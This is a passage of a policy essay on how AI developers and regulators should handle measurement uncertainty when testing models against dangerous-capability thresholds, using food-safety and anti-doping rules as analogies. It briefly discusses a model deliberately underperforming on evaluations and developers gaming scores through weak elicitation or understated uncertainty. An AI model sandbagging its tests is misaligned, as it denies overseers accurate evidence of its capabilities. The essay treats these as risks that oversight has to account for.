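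RSP 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Critics objected that the company had given up its most demanding promise just as its models were becoming capable enough for it to matter. Anthropic replied that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

Anthropic's reply implies a lower expected loss from a false pass, because one company's pause prevents less harm if a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model. The argument is valid for a single company, but if every developer applies it to its competitors, none of them pauses. It is more convincing from a company that also says what it would do if its competitors agreed to stop.

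The May change to CB-2 is a narrower case. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the old wording as focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists to cross the threshold. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an expert team three times as fast without replacing any missing specialist could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one.

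The new wording is easier to test and identifies a plausible bottleneck. But the timing could raise suspicion, because Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" about four months after the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent updates to this threshold and to the one for automated research, the two thresholds its newest models were closest to. A developer that changes a threshold could address this suspicion by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both verdicts.

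## Who bears the uncertainty

When a score falls in the uncertainty zone, guarded acceptance gives the benefit of the doubt to the people a false pass could harm, while guarded rejection gives it to the developer. Simple acceptance favours neither, so measurement error can hurt either side.

### The party that makes the claim

ISO 14253-1, the manufacturing standard with the 95% default, assigns the uncertainty to whoever is making the claim. A supplier claiming that a part meets its specification, or a customer claiming that it doesn't, has to allow for measurement error against their own claim. If the part is near the limit, it may be impossible for either of them to prove their claim.

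The model that scored 44 is in that position. Its developer cannot show with 95% confidence that the model is below 50, and a regulator cannot show with the same confidence that it is above 50. Under ISO's principle, the developer may not declare the model safe and the regulator may not punish the developer for crossing the threshold. Both restrictions can apply at once because adding safeguards and imposing a fine are separate decisions.

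European food law divides the burden in a similar way. The EU regulation on contaminants bars companies from selling food that contains more than the maximum level of a contaminant, with no allowance for measurement error. Officials who test the food must make that allowance. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007), last amended in 2024, they reject a batch only if the result exceeds the maximum level "beyond reasonable doubt", taking into account the expanded measurement uncertainty.

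Suppose the maximum level for mercury in a certain fish is 500 micrograms per kilogram. Officials would normally subtract U from the result and reject the lot only if the remainder was still above 500. A laboratory that uses its own validated method can qualify by keeping its standard uncertainty below a cap, which at this concentration is

√((LOD/2)² + (0.18 × 500)²)

where LOD is the limit of detection, the smallest amount the method can detect with reasonable certainty. With an LOD of 30, the highest the regulation allows here, the cap is about 91 micrograms. A laboratory at the cap could support a rejection only above 500 + 2 × 91, or about 682. A better laboratory, with a standard uncertainty of 25, could support one above 550.

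If the fish truly contains 600 micrograms, 20% over the limit, the first laboratory's result would lead to a rejection about 18% of the time and the second's about 98%. The seller therefore benefits from a noisy test but has little chance to make it noisier, because a state-authorised person takes the sample.

The seller also has some protection against a mistaken official test. Officials take separate samples for enforcement, defence and referee purposes from the same thoroughly mixed material, unless national rules on the seller's rights require otherwise. The seller can have the defence sample tested, and the referee sample is available if the result conflicts with the official one.

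### How anti-doping rules treat a doubtful result

Anti-doping authorities give athletes the benefit of the doubt only for certain substances. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances in the world anti-doping program* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) explains that any reported amount of most banned substances counts as a violation, even if the athlete did not mean to take it. The 2022 rules made an exception for eight substances that athletes are relatively likely to have taken for reasons other than performance. Each has a threshold, but a laboratory reports a violation only above a higher "decision limit", which is the threshold plus a guard band.

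The method is set out in WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian version of a technical document from the World Anti-Doping Agency. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1.00 microgram per millilitre of urine, and a laboratory's standard uncertainty may be at most 10% of that. The calculation is

1.00 + 1.645 × 0.10 = 1.1645

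which WADA rounds up to 1.20. Rounding up raises the confidence from 95% to almost 98% for a laboratory exactly at the cap. German Sport University Cologne's *S3 beta 2 agonists* gives the same threshold in the rules for 2026.

WADA also drops extra digits from the measured value instead of rounding it. In one of its examples, a laboratory measures a cannabis by-product at 216.7, and the decision limit is 216. The result counts as 216, which does not exceed the limit, so the laboratory reports it as negative.

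A result between the threshold and the decision limit is also negative, so the athlete avoids a penalty. But the laboratory recommends that the authorities consider the result when they choose whom to test in future.

These limits could protect guilty athletes. Duffy and colleagues point out that someone with a low level of a drug may be taking frequent small doses, or may have been tested near the end of a doping cycle. WADA addresses one form of this problem, possible concealment, by treating any identified amount of salbutamol as an adverse finding if the sample also contains a banned diuretic or another masking agent, unless the athlete has a medical exemption for salbutamol.

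AI policies could include a similar exception. A developer would lose the right to clear a model on its score if testers found that the model had deliberately underperformed, or that the developer had withheld its best scaffold from the test. The model might still be below the threshold, but the developer would have to show that another way.

The case of the cyclist Chris Froome shows that a guard band protects against measurement error but not against an imperfect proxy. According to WADA (2018), his sample contained 1,428 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre, adjusted for how concentrated the urine was, and the decision limit was 1,200. With the standard uncertainty at its 10% cap, his result was more than four standard uncertainties above the threshold of 1,000, so measurement error was a very unlikely explanation. But the rules allowed inhaled salbutamol up to a certain dose, and the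 concentration in urine is only a proxy for the dose taken. Froome satisfied a tribunal of cycling's governing body that a permitted dose could have produced his result.

Anti-doping authorities bear the uncertainty in the measurement, but an athlete over the decision limit has to resolve any doubt about whether the measured level indicates doping. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption puts a similar burden on AI providers, who can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

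### What each rule rewards

In food control and anti-doping, someone other than the regulated party takes the official measurements. Under ISO's principle, measurement uncertainty counts against a supplier who measures its own parts. AI developers are in a similar position to that supplier because they usually run the main tests on their own models.

The rule also affects how much a developer gains from better tests. The table shows the chance of passing for a model 6 points below the threshold of 50 under guarded acceptance, and for a model 6 points above it under guarded rejection, both at 95%.

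| Number of tasks | Safe model, truly at 44%, under guarded acceptance | Dangerous model, truly at 56%, under guarded rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 84% |
| 100 | 31% | 69% |
| 400 | 78% | 22% |

Under guarded acceptance, paying for 300 extra tasks more than doubles the safe model's chance of passing. Under guarded rejection, paying for extra tasks would make the dangerous model more likely to fail. Under simple acceptance, greater precision helps a developer that expects its model to be below the threshold and hurts one that expects its model to be above it.

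Under guarded acceptance, a developer with a dangerous model gains little from a noisy test, because the guard band widens as the noise increases. A model at the threshold has roughly a 5% chance of passing, however noisy the test is. This protection depends on u being reported honestly.

Suppose a developer's tasks are so similar that the true standard uncertainty is 10 points, but it treats them as independent and reports 5. Under guarded acceptance, a model exactly at the threshold would pass about 21% of the time. Under guarded rejection, the developer is instead tempted to overstate its uncertainty. If the true uncertainty is 5 points and the developer reports 10, a model at 60% passes about 90% of the time instead of 36%.

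A developer may understate u without meaning to deceive. Phillips and Krystek note that readers of calibration reports often judge a laboratory's quality by the size of the uncertainty. A developer that reports a wide range after careful work may look less competent than a rival that reports a narrow one.

The developer can also lower the score through weak elicitation, which benefits the developer under all three rules. Weak elicitation is harder to detect than a false score, because the developer can accurately describe everything it did and leave out what it could have done.

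WADA's fixed guard band removes part of the temptation, and a laboratory whose uncertainty exceeds the cap does not meet the requirements for reporting a violation. WADA bases most of its caps on how closely laboratories agreed in past rounds of testing, so it does not have to rely on any one laboratory's estimate of its own precision.

A fixed guard band would suit guarded acceptance less well, because a developer could no longer narrow the band by using a better test. A regulator could start with a cautious default, such as a u of 8 points, and accept a smaller value once an outside evaluator had confirmed it. In the example, the highest passing score would be 36 with the default and 45 with a confirmed u of 2.5 points.

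### What AI rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, comes closest to guarded acceptance. Signatories must include an appropriate safety margin when they decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The margin must account for possible changes in the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment. It must also account for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards, and for limitations of the assessment, including under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

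This margin covers much more than sampling error. The example company lowered its acceptance limit from 50 to 30.5 to allow for sampling error, weak elicitation and later improvements. It would still have to allow for safeguard failures, but it should do so in its estimate of the remaining risk, not in the capability score.

The code's reference to past accuracy could be especially useful. If the company's earlier scores had turned out to be 4 points too low on average after users had spent six months with each model, the company could lower the acceptance limit by 4 points and widen the guard band to reflect how much the errors varied. A developer can make this correction only if it checks its old verdicts.

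Food laboratories correct for a problem much like under-elicitation. When chemists extract a contaminant from food, some of it stays behind, so the European Commission requires them to adjust the result for "recovery", the share they extracted. If a method recovers 80% and gives a reading of 440, the corrected result is 550, so a sample that appeared to meet a limit of 500 is actually above it. Chemists can check their method on reference material whose true content they know, but AI testers have few equivalents.

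The code requires signatories to justify their margin but gives no number or confidence level. Two developers could therefore choose margins of 2 and 15 points for the same test and both argue that they had complied. This flexibility makes sense because the risks differ so much, but outsiders need to see the margin to judge whether it is adequate.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's approach, specifies a decision rule. SB 53 leaves developers to choose how to account for uncertainty.

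SB 53 may even discourage developers from publishing a specific rule. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a published requirement of 95% confidence is much easier to enforce than a promise to use careful judgement. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest but optimistic value of u might well qualify for this exemption.

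If the state sued, it would carry the burden of proof. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, a 50% requirement like that of simple acceptance. This standard is much weaker than "beyond reasonable doubt" in EU food control, where subtracting 2u corresponds to about 98% confidence.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The reported commitments do not include a decision rule, but the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could still include one.

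### People outside the decision

A hospital patient whose records are stolen with the help of a misclassified model never agreed to the "shared risk" of simple acceptance, and cannot inspect the test, negotiate the guard band or refuse the product.

Insurance could make developers pay for some of this risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit insurance cover for AI-related risks. An insurer would have a reason to charge less for a model with a large, independently checked test, so better measurement would save the developer money. But no ordinary policy would cover hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and insurance pays only after the harm has happened.

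A cautious verdict also burdens outsiders. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with filters meant to block help with weapons, it acknowledged that they might sometimes flag normal content. The company said it had cut these false positives tenfold since it first described the filters, and by half since it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It also let users switch to an older model, which it considered less risky, to continue an interrupted conversation.

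Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a harmless request that a filter blocks, whereas a false fail is a wrong verdict on a whole model. Filters will block some harmless requests even when the verdict on the model is right, but after a false fail the filters themselves are unnecessary.

If filters wrongly block one in 1,000 harmless requests, and users make 100 million such requests a week, the filters would block 100,000 of them. If the company fails the model that scored 44, there is an 88% chance that the extra filters were unnecessary, so the expected number of needless blocks is about 88,000 a week. Most would be a minor nuisance, but a few could delay a vaccine researcher or someone trying to fix a security flaw.

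People whose requests are blocked can complain, which gives the company a commercial reason to improve its filters. Anthropic's 85% cut in blocked biology requests for Claude Fable 5 suggests that much of the earlier blocking was avoidable. People who might be harmed by a false pass usually don't know beforehand that they are at risk, so they put much less pressure on the company.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Under guarded acceptance, a wealthy company can get a safe model through more easily than a poor one can, because it can pay for a larger test. If writing and running a task costs $1,000, a 100-task test costs $100,000 and a 1,000-task test costs $1 million. A safe model that truly solves 44% of the tasks would pass the small test 31% of the time and the large one 98% of the time.

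This is a real disadvantage for small companies, but loosening the rule for them would be a bad remedy because a dangerous model does the same damage whoever built it. A public institute could instead maintain a large, secret pool of tasks and let small developers use it at a low price. The burden also doesn't fall on every small developer, because many are not close to a dangerous threshold, and California's strictest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

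### The case for each allocation

The case for guarded acceptance is strongest when a developer wants to release a model without extra safeguards, because the developer profits from the release and can reduce the uncertainty by testing more, while the public can do neither. But the developer may not be able to reduce all of the uncertainty. If a law defines its threshold vaguely, testing cannot settle what the legislators meant, and it seems unfair for the developer alone to bear the uncertainty their wording created.

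Guarded rejection suits punishment because a fine or a public finding that a company broke the law can do lasting damage. The state should have clear evidence before it punishes, ideally from its own tests. Evidence that is too weak to justify a fine can still be strong enough to justify requiring safeguards. A regulator that used one standard for both would either punish companies on weak evidence or wait too long to protect the public.

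Simple acceptance is easiest to explain and works well when neither kind of error does much harm, such as when a company decides which of its models to test more closely. It can also work for higher-stakes decisions if u is strictly capped. With a cap of 1 point, measurement error would make much difference only for models within about 2 points of the threshold. Getting u that low would take about 2,500 independent tasks, and the cap would not reduce bias.

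A regulator can also use borderline results to trigger more testing, so that neither side gets the whole benefit of the doubt. Food inspectors do this with arsenic. The legal limit applies to inorganic arsenic, but laboratories may first measure total arsenic. If the total is below the limit, the sample passes, because the inorganic part cannot be larger than the total. Otherwise, the laboratory has to measure the inorganic part separately.

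The arsenic screen works because it can only overstate the quantity that matters. Most AI tests are more likely to understate a model's capability, so a low score on a quick test is a weaker reason to stop testing. A better equivalent would be a rule-out test that gives the model tools and hints an attacker wouldn't have. A model that still failed the tasks would be a good candidate to pass the screen, as long as it had really tried.

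Independent measurement addresses the developer's influence over both the score and its uncertainty, u. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that auditors should be able to choose the metrics and criteria. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such shopping makes a false pass more likely, as repeated testing does.

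A company that dislikes an outside auditor's verdict can hire someone else next year, so paying for an outside audit doesn't guarantee independence. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Auditors also depend on what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception, but they consider the top two infeasible for now.

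In the meantime, a regulator could adopt the food inspectors' three-sample method. It would divide a secret pool of tasks at random into three sets, one for the official test, one for an evaluator chosen by the developer and one for a referee. All three testers could use the same version of the model, since software can be copied perfectly. The main difficulty would be keeping the tasks secret. A developer that saw the referee's set could train the model on it.

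Any scheme that calls for more testing needs a rule for what happens until the result arrives. Anti-doping authorities let an athlete keep competing after a borderline result, which is reasonable when the possible harm is an unfair race. When the test is for a dangerous AI capability, the safeguards should usually stay on, which gives the developer a good reason to finish the test quickly. If the safeguards are off during the wait, the developer could gain more from a delay of a few months than from passing the test.

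## Reporting confidence to decision makers

The people who approve a release can weigh the uncertainty in a test only if the testers report it to them. A bare "fail" leaves them guessing whether the model scored 44 or 80. They also need the standard uncertainty, the decision rule, the conformance probability, the main sources of bias and the finding that would change the verdict. For the example company, all of this fits into about 80 words:

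> The model solved 44 of 100 tasks (44%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points). The threshold is 50%. Our rule, fixed before testing, requires 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold, so this model fails. The probability that it is below the threshold is 88% if our testers drew out its full ability, and 57% if they could have underestimated it by anywhere from 0 to 10 points. The model would pass if it solved 44% of 400 tasks and better elicitation could add at most 3 points.

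The last sentence lets the company's leaders decide which further work to pay for. The probability of being below the threshold would be just over 95% with both improvements, 59% with only the extra tasks, and 81% with only the better elicitation, so paying for only one would not produce a pass. These figures assume a flat prior, so the statement should also give the results under any other priors the company's experts hold.

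### Numbers, verbal scales and safety cases

Many organisations prefer words to numbers, and some publish tables that define the words. The best-known tables belong to the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and to US intelligence agencies, whose analytic standard is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets the IPCC's scale beside those of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO. The same probability gets different names:

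| Probability | IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | More likely than not | Likely | About as likely as not | Even chance |
| 88% | Likely | Very likely | Likely | Likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain | Extremely likely | Highly likely |

A company with a 95% rule needs a scale with a boundary at 95%, such as the ICD 203 or EFSA scale. The IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%, so a reader who saw only that term could not tell whether the model had passed. The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" officially means anything from 66% to 100%, which *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) calls unintuitive.

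ICD 203 doesn't allow analysts to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. The example company could write that its model is very likely below the threshold and, in a separate sentence, that it has low confidence in this judgement because it did little elicitation. A reader would then know that the 88% could change a lot.

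A structured safety argument, or safety case, sets out the reasons for a verdict as claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. A claim that the model is below the threshold might depend on three others, so that a sceptic can see which one to attack: that the tasks represent the dangerous ability, that testers drew out nearly all of it, and that the score was low enough. But the writers of a safety case can fill dozens of pages without saying how sure they are, so it works better as support for a short numerical statement than as a replacement for one.

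### How readers take words and numbers

Budescu and colleagues gave people eight sentences from IPCC reports, each with one of four terms such as "very likely", and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. One group had a link to the IPCC's table of official ranges, and the other saw the range in brackets after the term. According to Wintle and colleagues, interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. Participants with the link opened the table about one time in eight.

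In a later study, Budescu and colleagues tested 25 samples of people from 24 countries, in 17 languages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, reports that readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. An executive who reads that a model is "very likely" below a threshold may therefore infer a lower probability than the testers intended, and one who reads that a dangerous ability is "very unlikely" may infer a higher one.

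Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. They recruited 924 people, mostly Australian, who had signed up to hear about a larger research project, and showed them statements from US intelligence reports. Each person gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the analysts meant. The researchers measured how much that range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

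The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table, or in a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the term, helped much less. A system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) would probably have the same problem if it defined its terms in an appendix.

Developers might worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a central figure, while others also saw a range or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

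| What readers saw | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The drop for the verbal statement was statistically significant on both measures, but the differences for the range were not. Across all four experiments, though, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, and the verbal statement reduced it more than three times as much. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect, because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. On the contested subject of immigration, people's existing attitudes did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

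The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics from a survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

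When van der Bles and colleagues made the range four times as wide, readers did not perceive the number as any more uncertain, because they had no context for judging whether a range was wide. An executive who is given only a standard uncertainty may react much the same way to 2 points as to 8, although the model that scored 44 would pass a 95% rule at 2 points and fail it at 8. The conformance probability provides context by relating the uncertainty to the threshold.

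These experiments are an imperfect guide to decisions about AI. The readers were members of the public who had no decision to make, and the verbal statements were vaguer than a defined term like "very likely (80–95%)". A company's leaders can also ask the testers what they meant.

### The language of system cards and risk reports

In documents from 2026, developers report many exact test scores but often state their conclusions in undefined terms. The table gives some examples.

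| Phrase | What it leaves out | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" (Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5) | Any probability, and the size of the increase | Hardly, because no observation would contradict it |
| "No new concerning alignment properties" (Anthropic, Claude Opus 5) | The chance that the tests missed one | Partly, by testing the released model |
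| Results are "strong proxies" for the Pro version (OpenAI, GPT-5.5) | How far the two versions' results may differ | Yes, by testing both |
| Faster research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Anthropic, August risk report) | The probability that the factor is above 2 | Only with internal data |
| 1.9 times as fast, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 (METR) | Uncertainty from the choice of analysis, which METR reports separately | Partly, from the published graph |

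The label "very low" ranks a risk without giving its probability. If it covers everything below 1%, the risk could rise 900-fold, from 0.001% to 0.9%, without any change in the label. Anthropic's comparison with earlier Sonnet models at least shows the direction of the change. Its 2025 report on sabotage risk used "very low but not negligible", and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that would "contribute significantly" to a catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

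The phrase about a factor of 2 contains a number but leaves out the doubts that Anthropic recorded in the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have given a probability that the factor was above 2 without revealing anything about its methods.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that talk of auditing them is therefore premature. Probabilities would help with part of this problem. Although a single 90% judgement can't be proved wrong, a series of them can be scored, which isn't possible with a phrase like "very low". If a developer gave 20 independent verdicts at 90% confidence, about two should turn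 out to be wrong. If that confidence were justified, six or more would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so bad luck would be a poor explanation for that many errors.

### What redaction does

Even a well-stated probability is hard to check if the evidence for it is secret. METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic included a redaction summary. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

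Redaction of this kind makes readers rely on the evaluator's word instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a company has crossed a threshold, and believes that an evaluator with full access reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If the evaluator concludes that the company has crossed it, the reader's probability rises to 80%, whether seeing the hidden evidence would have raised it to 99% or only 60%. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

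METR's disclosure still helps, because readers know that important evidence is missing and can allow for more uncertainty. Its report also has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the disclosure and the table, a reader might have mistaken the published benchmark analysis for METR's whole case.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a reader can trust a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but made no redactions. They called the review relatively lightweight and had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The November team saw far more and could publish a smaller share of it. The most important question is whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. Sato explained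 that the conclusions of METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 did not depend on what METR had withheld, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning.

Elected officials have had no better access than other outsiders. In November 2026, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing commercial secrets but argued that the company could still show them to a committee in private. That seems right, provided the committee can keep the material secure and has advisers who can interpret it.

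### Testing whether decision makers understand

Access to the evidence achieves little if the person who signs the approval does not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to assess that understanding. People used to have to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, so a good safety case was evidence that somebody understood the system. The researchers argue that this no longer holds when staff work under time pressure and AI can write documents that merely look coherent.

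Their method has two parts. The first is an "Understanding Basis", which justifies the safety argument itself. It has to show that the argument is logically sound, rests on evidence, uses simplifications that are true enough for the decision, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't.

The second is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision maker claims to understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and how the company has framed that decision. For each, the decision maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also states what they do not understand and whether that matters.

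For the example company, a test of prediction could involve asking how the 57% probability would change if the model solved the same share of 400 tasks with the same prompts. The correct answer is that it would barely change. Someone who expected it to reach 95% would have missed the difference between random error and bias, and might approve an expensive test that could not settle the question. A test of revision could then involve presenting new evidence that better prompts add 8 points and asking for a new verdict.

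Barrett and colleagues worked through the case of a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent, and the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The analysis also led them to improve the robot maker's safety case and system. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a leader who understands from one whom the staff have coached. Coaching would be harder if the assessor came from outside the team that wrote the safety case and asked questions the leader had not seen.

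### False precision and hidden disagreement

Organisations often report confidence in words because they reasonably fear that numbers will seem more precise than they are. The example company's 88% depends on an assumption about elicitation that no experiment has confirmed, so an executive who saw only "88%" would be badly informed.

But vague words do not remove the problem, and they can also hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that verbal terms can help bridge disagreements between authors. That may be useful when scientists have to agree on a text, but it is harmful when a company has to choose between pass and fail. Suppose one adviser thinks a model is 70% likely to be below the threshold and another thinks 97%. Both could sign a report that used the IPCC's "likely", and the person who approved the release would never learn that they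 disagreed about the verdict.

The company can avoid most false precision by rounding its figures and giving a range, such as "about 55% to 90%, depending mainly on elicitation". If its advisers disagree, it can report each adviser's figure and reasoning. Some doubts, such as whether a model deliberately underperformed, are harder to put into numbers, and the testers should describe those in words and say why they gave no figure.

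Leaders who decline to give a probability still have to pass or fail the model. If they consider a false pass 19 times as bad as a false fail and they pass the model, they have acted as if they were at least 95% sure that it should pass.
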